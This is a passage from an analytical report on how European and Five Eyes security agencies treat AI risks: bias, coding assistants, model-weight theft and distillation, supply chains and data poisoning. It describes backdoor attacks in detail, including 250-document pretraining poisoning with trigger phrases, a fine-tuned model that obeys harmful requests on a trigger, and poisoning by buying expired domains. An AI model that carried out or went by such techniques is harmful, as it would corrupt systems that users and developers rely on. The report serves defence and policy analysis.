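Some weaknesses appear in the list twice, once as an accident and once as an attack. Language models are sensitive to small changes in their input, so a user who makes many spelling mistakes may get a wrong answer. An attacker can misspell words deliberately to get hate speech past an automatic filter. A model may also act on an imperative sentence in a web page it was only supposed to summarise, whether or not the page's owner wrote the sentence to manipulate it.

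This gives a security agency a good reason to study ordinary errors, because attackers can look for the same errors that users run into by accident. An agency that started from known attacks could miss a weakness until somebody exploited it. The argument doesn't apply to every risk on BSI's list. A model whose knowledge is a year out of date may well mislead a user, but it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from it.

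BSI's staff applied the list to their own work when they used a language model to help translate the report into English. They dismissed the risk of leaking confidential information because the German version was already public. They then proofread the translation for invented content.

BSI was looking beyond attacks before chatbots became popular. Its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*, published on 2 February 2021, extends an older catalogue for cloud services in general. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* lists AIC4's subjects as security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. An independent auditor checks a service against the criteria and writes a report. Customers, who can't inspect the service themselves, can use the report in their own risk analysis.

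AIC4 has limited force. It is voluntary, and an audit doesn't lead to a certificate. BSI doesn't select the auditors or read their reports. The provider itself analyses how much explanation its customers need, then documents the measures it has taken and their shortcomings. BSI admits that it is still unsettled how far auditors can test explainability or robustness. It has also paused updates to the catalogue while international standards are being developed.

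BSI limits its treatment of bias much as ANSSI does. It says it has "no mandate to make statements on ethical or moral issues", so AIC4 covers bias only where it affects information security.

Other parts of the programme have fewer such limits. BSI set up a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence in 2019, and *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of BSI's work, lists fairness and non-discrimination among the centre's subjects. Since the same year, BSI has worked with Germany's technical inspection associations on requirements for AI in transport. A car has to recognise a traffic sign in bad weather, or when the sign is dirty or the camera is damaged, and these are problems of model behaviour that involve no attacker.

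BSI's 2025 paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* is closer to ordinary security work. It covers methods that produce an explanation after a model has made its decision, and warns assessors about relying on them.

In July 2025 BSI published a white paper on bias. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published white paper on bias* reports that the paper describes 11 types of bias and advises organisations to name staff responsible for the problem and keep looking for it throughout a model's life. BSI defines bias as unequal, and therefore discriminatory, treatment of users or companies, according to datenschutz notizen's *BSI white paper on bias in artificial intelligence*. CADE's *Germany’s cybersecurity agency warns of hidden dangers in biased AI systems* points out that BSI presents bias as a danger to cybersecurity as well as to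 fairness. Even so, the definition is about how a system treats people, which is much broader than the aspects of bias that AIC4 covers.

Also in July 2025, BSI published a catalogue for checking the quality of training data. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), the catalogue turns requirements in the EU's AI Act, such as relevance, accuracy and completeness, into specific measures and metrics. In 2024, ANSSI had named the same three qualities as examples of the business criteria it would not cover.

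BSI has also written test criteria for AI in finance and in public administration. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, by the security firm usd, describes the finance catalogue as a practical way for banks to test their systems against the AI Act. A BSI catalogue summarised by the consultancy iason (2025) has a fairness section that includes "ethical considerations" and accessibility.

The table compares ANSSI's 2024 recommendations with BSI's work as a whole.

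| Subject | ANSSI, 2024 recommendations | BSI |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A reason to require human approval of critical actions | A risk of proper use in its own right |
| Data quality | Out of scope | Criteria in AIC4 and a separate catalogue in 2025 |
| Performance | Out of scope, but organisations should test answers before launch | Criteria in AIC4 |
| Robustness | Tests against attacks | Tests against attacks, and against dirt and bad weather |
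| Explainability | Part of traceability, useful for investigating incidents | Criteria in AIC4 and a paper on the limits of current methods |
| Bias and fairness | Ethics lies outside its expertise | Security aspects only in AIC4, discrimination in the 2025 white paper |
| Data protection law | Left to CNIL | No statement on legal compliance |

### Joint work on coding assistants

ANSSI did address the quality of a model's output in a paper it wrote with BSI about AI tools for programmers. ANSSI (2024) announced the paper on 4 October 2024, about five months after its own recommendations. ANSSI and BSI's *AI Coding Assistants* (2024) collects research on how often such tools make mistakes. In a study from Purdue University, a language model gave incorrect answers to half of the programming questions. Researchers at New York University found security vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs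 that coding assistants wrote.

In a third study, 16 models produced 576,000 code samples that referred to 2.23 million software packages. Of those packages, 19.7% did not exist. An attacker can exploit these errors by finding out which names a model tends to invent, publishing a malicious package under one of them and waiting for a programmer to install it.

The studies date from 2022 to 2024, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often the tools of 2026 make mistakes. The agencies' advice depends less on the exact rates. They say that developers should check and understand AI-generated code, and that a company whose programmers produce more code will need more capacity to review it. ANSSI and BSI found no conclusive evidence at the time that the assistants made programmers more productive, and called for an independent study.

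Bad code clearly falls within a security agency's mission, since a programming error can itself be a vulnerability. ANSSI could write about it without addressing the quality of other output, such as medical summaries.

Neither agency signed the Five Eyes' May 2026 guidance on AI agents. ANSSI's list of jointly led publications for 2026 contains the software bill of materials for AI and a 27 May declaration by the G7's cybersecurity working group. Neither title mentions agents or frontier models, but the list doesn't include what each agency publishes alone.

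ANSSI's strict 2024 recommendations already apply to agents. An agent that creates privileged accounts or sets up virtual machines without human approval would break the rule on critical actions. ANSSI also wants organisations to limit or even prohibit automatic actions when an AI system is working with uncontrolled material such as incoming email. An organisation that followed this advice exactly would have little use for an agent that reads and handles email unsupervised.

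### Does the mandate explain the difference?

BSI's duties give it some reason to study models that nobody is attacking. It is responsible for consumer protection, and consumers want to know both whether a product works and whether a criminal can break into it. BSI defines the transparency of AI systems with consumers as well as developers in mind, and its explainability paper discusses what explainability methods can do for consumer protection. BSI's certification role is a weaker explanation for its broad scope. Testers need to know how a product behaves normally, but ANSSI also certifies products and drew the opposite conclusion about what to cover.

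The AI Act influenced BSI's work in 2025. The catalogues for training data and finance translate the Act's requirements into tests, and heise online's *Data quality* notes that these requirements are no longer voluntary, particularly for high-risk systems. But preparing tests for a law is different from having a legal duty to enforce it. The Act also applies in France, and years before it became law, BSI had already set up its AI centre and published AIC4.

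The biggest problem for the explanation is that BSI, which by its own account has no mandate on ethical issues, has published a white paper on discrimination by AI systems. BSI could reply that it treats bias as a measurable technical fault and leaves the moral judgement to others. That distinction is reasonable, but it means the wording of the mandate didn't decide whether BSI would take up the subject.

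ANSSI may have less need to cover these subjects because other bodies already do. It refers readers to CNIL, from which it also takes its three kinds of attack and its definition of explainability. This explains why ANSSI doesn't discuss personal data, though BSI makes no statements on data protection law either. It is a weaker explanation for data quality and performance, where the agencies differ most. ANSSI also refers readers to BSI, so the breadth of the German programme may have made it easier for ANSSI to keep its own guidance narrow.

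The contrast owes more to the type of document than to timing, which explains very little because the agencies were writing about the same technology in the same month. ANSSI wrote a technical guide for people who build and run systems, whereas Alt and colleagues wrote for organisations that had not yet decided whether to use generative AI. ANSSI's contributions to the coding paper and the Paris analysis suggest that some of the contrast would probably disappear if it wrote a general survey of risks.

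Expertise fits the record better than any of these explanations. BSI has had a centre for AI since 2019, its report on generative AI has fifteen named authors, and in 2020 a BSI team won an international competition by applying AI to cryptography. ANSSI gives expertise as its reason for leaving out ethics and privacy. That wording is limited evidence, however, because the English text is a courtesy translation and the French *compétence* can mean legal authority as well as skill.

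Expertise and mandate are also hard to separate, since an agency hires people for the work it thinks it should do. The most likely explanation is that BSI's mandate allowed research on how models behave, and that BSI decided early to hire people who could do it. Comparing the two agencies' AI staff and budgets since 2019 would be a good test of this.

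## Model theft: copied weights and imitated models

ANSSI counts the theft of a model's parameters among the attacks that concern a security agency, though it leaves the quality of a model's answers to others. In their 2023 guidelines, the NCSC and CISA warn that attackers can take a model by copying its weights, or by asking it many questions and using the answers to reconstruct it.

### Copying and reconstructing

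A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model on other computers without paying to train it. According to RAND's report on securing the weights of frontier models (2024), GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief would also need the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

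A frontier model's weights are easier to guard than its architecture, because an engineer can memorize the architecture but the weights take up terabytes. If a data centre's hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte takes over eleven days, and somebody may notice in that time. Few employees need to read the full set of weights, so a company can also give its staff software that lets them use the model without copying it.

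Model extraction means reconstructing a model by querying it. Suppose a program predicts house prices with the formula *price = a × area + b × rooms + c*. Anyone who gets its predictions for three suitably different houses can solve for the three weights, *a*, *b* and *c*. A large language model has billions of weights and a far more complicated formula. Through ordinary customer access, researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models, the matrices that turn tokens into numbers. Experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether an attacker could recover the rest, with answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

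An imitator can also manage without the original weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. In symbols:

- Distillation: choose φ to minimise E[D(T(x), S(φ, x))], with x drawn from the questions the developer asks.

Here φ stands for the student's weights, T(x) for the teacher's answer, S(φ, x) for the student's answer and D for the difference between the two answers. The average covers only the questions the developer asks, so the student mostly learns the skills those questions require. A developer who wants a good programming model therefore asks the teacher about programming.

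AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore separates "adversarial" distillation from authorised distillation.

Stronger access controls help against someone who copies weights, because that person has to get past them. They help much less against extraction, since the imitator may be a paying customer who is entitled to ask each question. The provider has to recognise extraction from the pattern across thousands of requests that each look harmless.

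### The NSA's advice to organisations that run models

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) was the first publication of the agency's AI Security Center, co-written with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of the other Five Eyes countries. It is for organisations that run externally built AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat and the stakes are high. It is not meant for companies that use a chatbot on the provider's servers. In its press release, NSA (2024) described the intended readers more narrowly, as defence companies and the owners of National Security Systems, the government's most sensitive networks.

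The agencies call weights "the essence of the AI system" and want very few people to have access to them. They recommend requiring two people to act together to reach the weights. They advise organisations to encrypt the files, keep the keys in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device), and store the weights in a vault or a separate, highly restricted part of the network. They also recommend switching off any communication functions the storage hardware doesn't need and protecting the hardware against side channels, such as the electromagnetic signals it gives off while running.

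Several measures also make extraction harder. The interface should return only the data a task requires. For example, a model that returns the exact probability of every possible next word reveals more per query than one that returns only text. The organisation should log inputs and outputs, watch for very frequent or repetitive queries, and look for users who collect answers in bulk.

The agencies also recommend digital signatures, which confirm where a file came from, and a stored hash of every release. These can show that somebody has tampered with a model, but they can't prevent theft or reveal it, since a stolen copy has the same hash as the original.

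NSA and its partners leave much of the security work to the developer. They tell the deploying organisation to require a threat model from the developer, put security requirements into contracts, prefer products that are secure by design, and examine the developer's list of data sources "when available". They refer readers to the 2023 guidelines for advice on design and development. A hospital that hosts its own language model could follow all this advice and still depend on a developer that keeps another copy of the same weights on a badly protected server.

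### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers, writing for AI developers, interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery, extortion and a military takeover of the data centre. Most of these methods have already worked against real targets. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

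The experts also estimated, on a scale of one to five, how likely a single operation was to succeed with each method. Even when a method scores low, the chance that someone succeeds can be high if many people try. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Eight of the methods are probably feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against them. RAND therefore defines its security levels by which attackers a system should be able to stop.

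| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access control, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
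| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, processors that protect weights while using them, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

At SL5, the developer would need the same level of protection as top secret intelligence. It would supervise everyone with access to the weights, including people with clearance, and stop them from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. It would write its own software or buy it only from extremely reliable suppliers. If an important system failed, staff couldn't connect an outside device to repair it, because security would take priority over keeping the service running.

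This is hard to combine with selling access to a model over the internet. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5 yet, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It called for new hardware that would let customers use a model without exposing its weights. It also expected developers to need help from the national security community.

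The higher levels rest on weaker evidence than the lower ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen employees at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

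The NSA's advice includes measures from several of RAND's levels. Multifactor login belongs to SL1, joint authorisation to SL3, and isolated storage to SL4. The NSA and its partners tell organisations to adapt the measures to their own threats, but don't say which attackers each one would stop. This flexibility suits a varied audience, but organisations will find it hard to tell whether they have done enough.

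By the time of RAND's report, developers had promised to match security to risk in documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. RAND found that these policies did not yet set out concrete security plans. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker acknowledged that this was an informed guess, because the companies do not publish this information. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn RAND's highest level into requirements for data centres.

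### The dispute over distillation

The public dispute over model theft in 2026 has been about imitation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that early in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale. In April, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made similar accusations in a memo. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that he described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and said the government would share intelligence with American companies.

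NSA, CISA and the FBI followed in September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They describe a grey market in which resellers called "transfer stations" hide where requests come from and developers share pools of premium subscriptions. When a provider blocks one pathway, the operators' software switches to another.

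The agencies list the models that each company allegedly used but show little of the evidence. They say that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on data it took between late 2024 and mid-2025. They include GPT-5 among the sources, even though R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but the agencies don't distinguish between versions.

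Reuters found independent evidence that distillation is common in China. Its journalists reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports. Some describe researchers using American models to produce training material. Openly published documents are weaker evidence of covert campaigns, however.

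The claim that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy is harder to accept. According to The Straits Times, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Such a delay would be surprising if Moonshot mainly needed answers from other companies' models.

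The countermeasures advised in September include deceiving suspects. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), providers should look for accounts that run continuously, without normal human pauses, or reach their usage limits unusually fast. They can then limit the reasoning in their answers to those accounts, or secretly switch them to a weaker model. An honest customer, such as a hospital that summarises records all night, could trigger the same alarm and get worse summaries without knowing why. That would be hard to reconcile with the "radical transparency" that CISA and the NCSC asked of providers in 2023.

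These measures also can't stop an imitator who never contacts the provider. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

Whether any of this is theft is disputed. Distillation is not illegal in itself. In July, Chinese officials defended it to their American counterparts as a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. Tom's Hardware notes the argument that American companies trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over covert distillation that amounts to theft. But the US had delayed putting DeepSeek on its trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with China, according to AsiaOne's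 *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*.

The campaigns also do not fit well with the agencies' usual idea of a breach of confidentiality, because the providers mostly sent the answers to accounts they had agreed to serve. The case for a breach is stronger when someone extracts a model's hidden chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a provider chooses not to show. Otherwise, the agencies object that the companies broke the terms of use, evaded regional restrictions and threatened American technological leadership. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned that distillation could "close the gap in advancements made by American companies".

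### What a theft takes away

Andersen's warning is about national advantage. In the 2024 guidance, NSA and its partners were more concerned with property, and described the weights as the product of costly computing, data and algorithms. They mentioned that attackers might take over AI systems for malicious purposes, but said little about what a thief could do with a copied model.

Safety researchers also point out that theft removes the safeguards the developer controls. While a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can filter questions and answers, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw a dangerous version. The developer can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. The thief can also retrain the copy so that it stops refusing harmful requests. RAND cites the risk of unrestricted, unmonitored misuse as a reason to protect weights.

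Preventing commercial loss and protecting people from harm can call for different priorities. If a competitor steals a model that predicts which advertisements people will click on, the owner may lose a lot of money without anyone being in danger. A two-year-old model that can help someone make a weapon may have little commercial value, but its developer still has good reason to guard it.

Distillation raises the safety concern less directly, because the student is a different and usually weaker model whose developer decides what safeguards to add. Kratsios complained that copying strips out safety protections, but he described protections meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Safety researchers worry more about losing the protections that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

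An openly released model raises the concern about safeguards without the concern about stolen property. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them. The developer loses no property because it chose to give the model away, and although a rival country may gain from the release, the developer chose to allow that too. But the developer loses control over safeguards just as it would after a theft, and it loses that control with everyone who downloads the model instead of a single thief.

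The risk of running a model without its filters depends on what the model can do. One that can only summarise patient records is unlikely to be dangerous. RAND excludes published models from its analysis because guarding individual copies no longer helps, and says developers should consider before release whether the risks justify controlling access. The NSA's 2024 guidance is for organisations that receive models someone else has already decided to supply, and it doesn't cover that decision.

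The September advisory shows how easily the concerns get mixed up. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, but OpenAI had already published its weights, so it is hard to see what Moonshot could have taken from it that wasn't already public.

An organisation that uses an open model may still have weights worth protecting. If a hospital trains an open model further on its own records, the new weights may reveal patient data. ANSSI's rule that a model is as sensitive as its training data applies to the new weights even though the original model is freely available.

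### Advice for the wrong readers?

Only a few companies hold the weights that a foreign state would most want to steal, but the NSA's most detailed advice on protecting weights is for those companies' customers. RAND wrote the detailed plan for the companies themselves. This looks like a serious gap in the agencies' guidance. The NSA is a signals intelligence agency, and four of its six co-authors on the 2024 guidance are part of such agencies, so they should know a great deal about state attackers.

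Customers sometimes hold a copy of a model's weights. When a developer lets a defence company run a model on the company's premises, a spy can try to steal the weights from either organisation. RAND counts such installations among the five environments that need protection, and lists targeting less secure copies among the methods of attack. Advice to deployers therefore also protects developers who hand over their weights, but not models that never leave the developer's servers.

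The agencies have also begun to address developers directly. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI asked American AI companies to detect distillation, alter their responses to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another. In October, CISA and the NSA published advice for frontier developers on securing the environments where they test models. These documents only partly meet the objection, because distillation and testing are narrower subjects than defending weights against a foreign intelligence service.

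The agencies may do more in private. Kratsios promised to share intelligence, and publishing details of a foreign service's methods would warn the attackers, so a government has good reasons to brief a laboratory confidentially. The public guidance is therefore weak evidence of how much help the laboratories receive.

A confidential briefing may help a laboratory keep out a foreign intelligence service, but it doesn't let legislators or customers judge whether the laboratory's security is good enough to do so. RAND argues that when a company's security affects the whole public, policymakers need to understand what its measures would achieve.

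## Supply chains: data, models and components from others

A software firm that downloads an open-weight model has to trust everyone who helped make it. Ordinary software has the same problem on a smaller scale. A program that books hospital appointments may use hundreds of libraries written by other people, and an attacker who corrupts one library can reach every program that depends on it.

An AI system has libraries too, but it also has parts that nobody wrote as code. Its model was trained on datasets that other people collected, often from the public web. A second company may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) and published its own version. The system may call outside services while it runs, and an agent may also use tools written by strangers, some of whom may be malicious. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on AI supply chains (2025)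 also includes hardware, because specialised AI chips come with their own drivers and firmware. The centre revised this guidance in March 2026 with the NSA and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

*AI Data Security* (2025), which NSA wrote with CISA and other partners, warns that bad data can damage the models trained on it and any later models built on those.

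### One model from source to deployment

Suppose the firm that makes the hospital's summariser stops renting a language model and downloads a free one from a sharing platform. The table draws on the Australian and American advice to follow the model from its training data to the hospital. A "backdoor" is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

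| Step | What could go wrong | Check most likely to catch it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone collects training data from the web | A stranger changes the pages | Hashes of the original data | Data that was bad from the start |
| The developer trains the model | An intruder or employee tampers with the data | Signed data and a log of every change | Outsiders can't run this check themselves |
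| Another company fine-tunes and republishes it | The company adds a backdoor | Records of the model's ancestry, performance tests | A trigger that isn't in the tests |
| The publisher packages it as a file | Someone adds a malicious program | A file format that can't run programs, a malware scanner | New ways of hiding malware |
| The firm downloads it | Someone swaps the file | A hash or digital signature | Changes made before publication |
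| The firm installs the libraries it needs | A library is fake or compromised | A list of components, malware scans | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| The firm fine-tunes it on hospital records | Someone corrupts the records | Access controls, signed changes, new tests | Honest mistakes by authorised staff |
| The hospital runs and updates it | Someone installs an unapproved version, or the model gets worse | A registry of approved versions, monitoring | Rare misbehaviour |

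The packaging step matters because of the hidden programs that the 2023 guidelines warned about. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, research in 2025 found that people were still getting malicious model files past the security checks of popular sharing platforms. The centre recommends formats that hold only weights and can't run anything, and says they rarely have significant downsides. Attackers can also split malware into pieces and hide them among the weights. Compressing the model or removing some of its weights may break up the malware, but often makes the model perform worse. Either step also changes the file's hash, so the firm would need to record the new one.

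In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, so people who installed it also installed software that mined cryptocurrency for someone else.

The March 2026 revision of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) added sections on performance testing and on quarantining outside data. The firm should test the summariser before approving it and periodically afterwards, since a change in its results may be a sign of tampering. It must also protect the records it uses for comparison, because the comparison is worthless if an attacker has corrupted those too.

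The Australian guidance also counts low-quality and biased data as a risk, because they can make a model inaccurate even when nobody has tampered with it. It matches the other risks to entries in NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, but for bad data it lists "None (not an intentional attack)".

The firm can do most of the later checks itself, much as it would for any other software. But other people collected the data and did most of the training before the firm found the model, so for those steps it has to rely on whatever records they kept.

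### The 2025 guidance on data security

The NSA and its partners published *AI Data Security* on 22 May 2025, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The partners were the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Canada's Cyber Centre, which had joined the NSA in issuing guidance on deploying AI in 2024, was not among them. *AI Data Security* is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

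Their starting point is that a machine learning model takes its decision rules from data, so anyone who can change the data can change the rules. They recommend ten practices. Those on provenance, signing and storage fit together as follows:

- **Provenance** is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. An organisation should keep this record in a signed database that people can add to but not rewrite.
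- **Signing** means attaching a digital signature to the original data, and having each person who later changes it sign the new version. This also applies to the data for fine-tuning and to human feedback.
- **Storage** should be encrypted and on certified devices. Before each training run, the organisation should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should stop the training and audit the whole database.

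If a hospital clerk corrects the label on an X-ray, for example, the database keeps the old label, the new one and the clerk's signature. If a model trained on those X-rays later makes strange mistakes, investigators can find out who changed what.

The remaining practices mostly come from ordinary data protection. They include access controls, masking personal details, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. The agencies also say that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, so a summary of a confidential record is confidential too.

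The guidance then covers three areas of risk, starting with the **data supply chain**. NSA and its partners discuss several ways of building a dataset from the web. Some curators publish a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the material later. The agencies recommend that these curators publish a hash for every item, so that users can discard anything that has changed. Websites such as Wikipedia publish snapshots of their own pages. The agencies advise these sites to capture the pages in a random order, or to hold back recent edits until someone has reviewed them.

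A raw crawl of the web has no curator and no trusted original to compare it with, so the agencies suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites. If an organisation can't check such data properly, they advise against using it until there are better ways to establish trust.

A firm that downloads a finished model never handles the training data, so it should ask the developer to certify that the data contained nothing "known" to be compromised. This certification covers only problems the developer knows about. The agencies admit that filtering bad material out of web-scale data is still a "best-effort endeavor" and that they can't yet prescribe precise methods.

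The part on **maliciously modified data** covers deliberate poisoning, for which the agencies recommend filtering out unusual items and comparing the answers of several models. Despite its name, it also covers missing documentation, duplicate records and statistical bias. For example, if a hospital collects most of its X-rays at one clinic, its data may be biased even though nobody modified it.

**Data drift**, in which a model's inputs stop resembling its training data, can happen without an attacker. NSA and its partners call it "natural and expected". A supplier might switch from miles to kilometres, or two companies might merge and a monitoring system might flag the new staff's normal behaviour as an intrusion. The agencies recommend watching inputs and outputs and regularly retraining the model on current data. Somebody could have poisoned the new data, so they want organisations to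 verify and validate the model every time they retrain it.

They also suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be poisoning. This may help an investigator decide where to look first, but it isn't very reliable. The switch to kilometres, their own example of drift, would be abrupt, and an attacker could poison the data gradually. A model with a backdoor may also show no change in its everyday performance, because the backdoor takes effect only when the trigger appears.

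### How practical is data poisoning?

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an attacker could get poisoned data into a model's training set, which researchers had for years taken for granted when studying the effects of such data. It examined ten popular datasets that were lists of web addresses pointing to images. Some of the domains on the lists had expired, and anyone who bought one could choose which images future users would download from it.

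The researchers counted the images on domains that were for sale. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large sets of captioned images, LAION-400M (40,000 of its 400 million images) or COYO-700M. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of each of the ten datasets. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors with as little as 0.001% to 0.01% of the data, although in some, the attacker could also change the captions, which the owner of a domain can't do.

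Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They told the maintainers about the weakness, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended integrity checks. The checks can also reject harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. The NSA's advice on hashes and snapshots follows this study closely and repeats the $60 figure.

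Access to 0.01% of a dataset sounds worrying, but it wasn't clear that so small a share would matter to a large language model. Research on poisoning during pretraining, the long first phase of a model's training, had usually assumed that an attacker needed a fixed *share* of the data. On that assumption, the number of poisoned documents is

N = s × D / ℓ

where s is the share, D the size of the training set in tokens and ℓ the average length of a poisoned document. N grows with D, so the largest models would be the hardest to poison. With a share of 0.1%, a training set of 260 billion tokens and documents of 1,680 tokens, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents.

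*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that the assumption was wrong in the cases it studied. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times, making 72 models in total.

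The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with an increase of over 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about one token in 620,000.

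Souly and colleagues also tested whether this held for attacks that don't produce gibberish. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference to the attack. Without the trigger, the model still refused such requests, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model without the backdoor.

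Souly and colleagues tested simple, easily measured behaviours like producing gibberish and switching languages. They didn't test whether 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as giving plausible but wrong doses for one drug. Their largest model was also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

It is also unclear whether such a backdoor would survive the training that follows pretraining, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues didn't test their pretraining backdoors against a realistic version of this training, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive. In their language experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) lists their study among those that show such behaviours surviving later training,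 which is more than they claim. It examines the harder question of whether poisoned web pages could make a fully trained agent carry out a harmful action.

There is much less public evidence of real attacks. The Australian guidance states that joint reporting on AI data security "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data. This seems to refer to the NSA's May 2025 guidance, which describes methods and cites research but names no victim. The Australian centre also mentions 2025 research that found several affected organisations, but doesn't name them. The experiments are good evidence that poisoning can work, but they don't show how often it happens.

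### What the experiments mean for the advice

The NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples when there are only a few, but this advice looks weaker after the 2025 study. In the fine-tuning experiment, a hundredfold increase in clean data hardly helped. A likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so it never contradicts what the model has learned about the trigger. The advice may still work against false statements, the problem the agencies were discussing, because accurate documents contradict them. Clean data may also help more if the model sees it after the poisoned data instead of mixed in with it.

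Spot checks are unlikely to find so few poisoned documents. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the training set for the 13-billion-parameter model would contain about 155 million documents. A team that read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding even one of the 250. An automatic filter can check every document, but it has to recognise the poisoned ones. That should be easy enough with gibberish and much harder with a well-written page containing a false claim.

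The study strengthens the case for hashes, trusted sources and review before publication. When a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough for an attack, keeping them out of the data matters more than diluting them. Souly and colleagues also point out that defenders have an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model with methods the attacker didn't anticipate.

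### A bill of materials for AI

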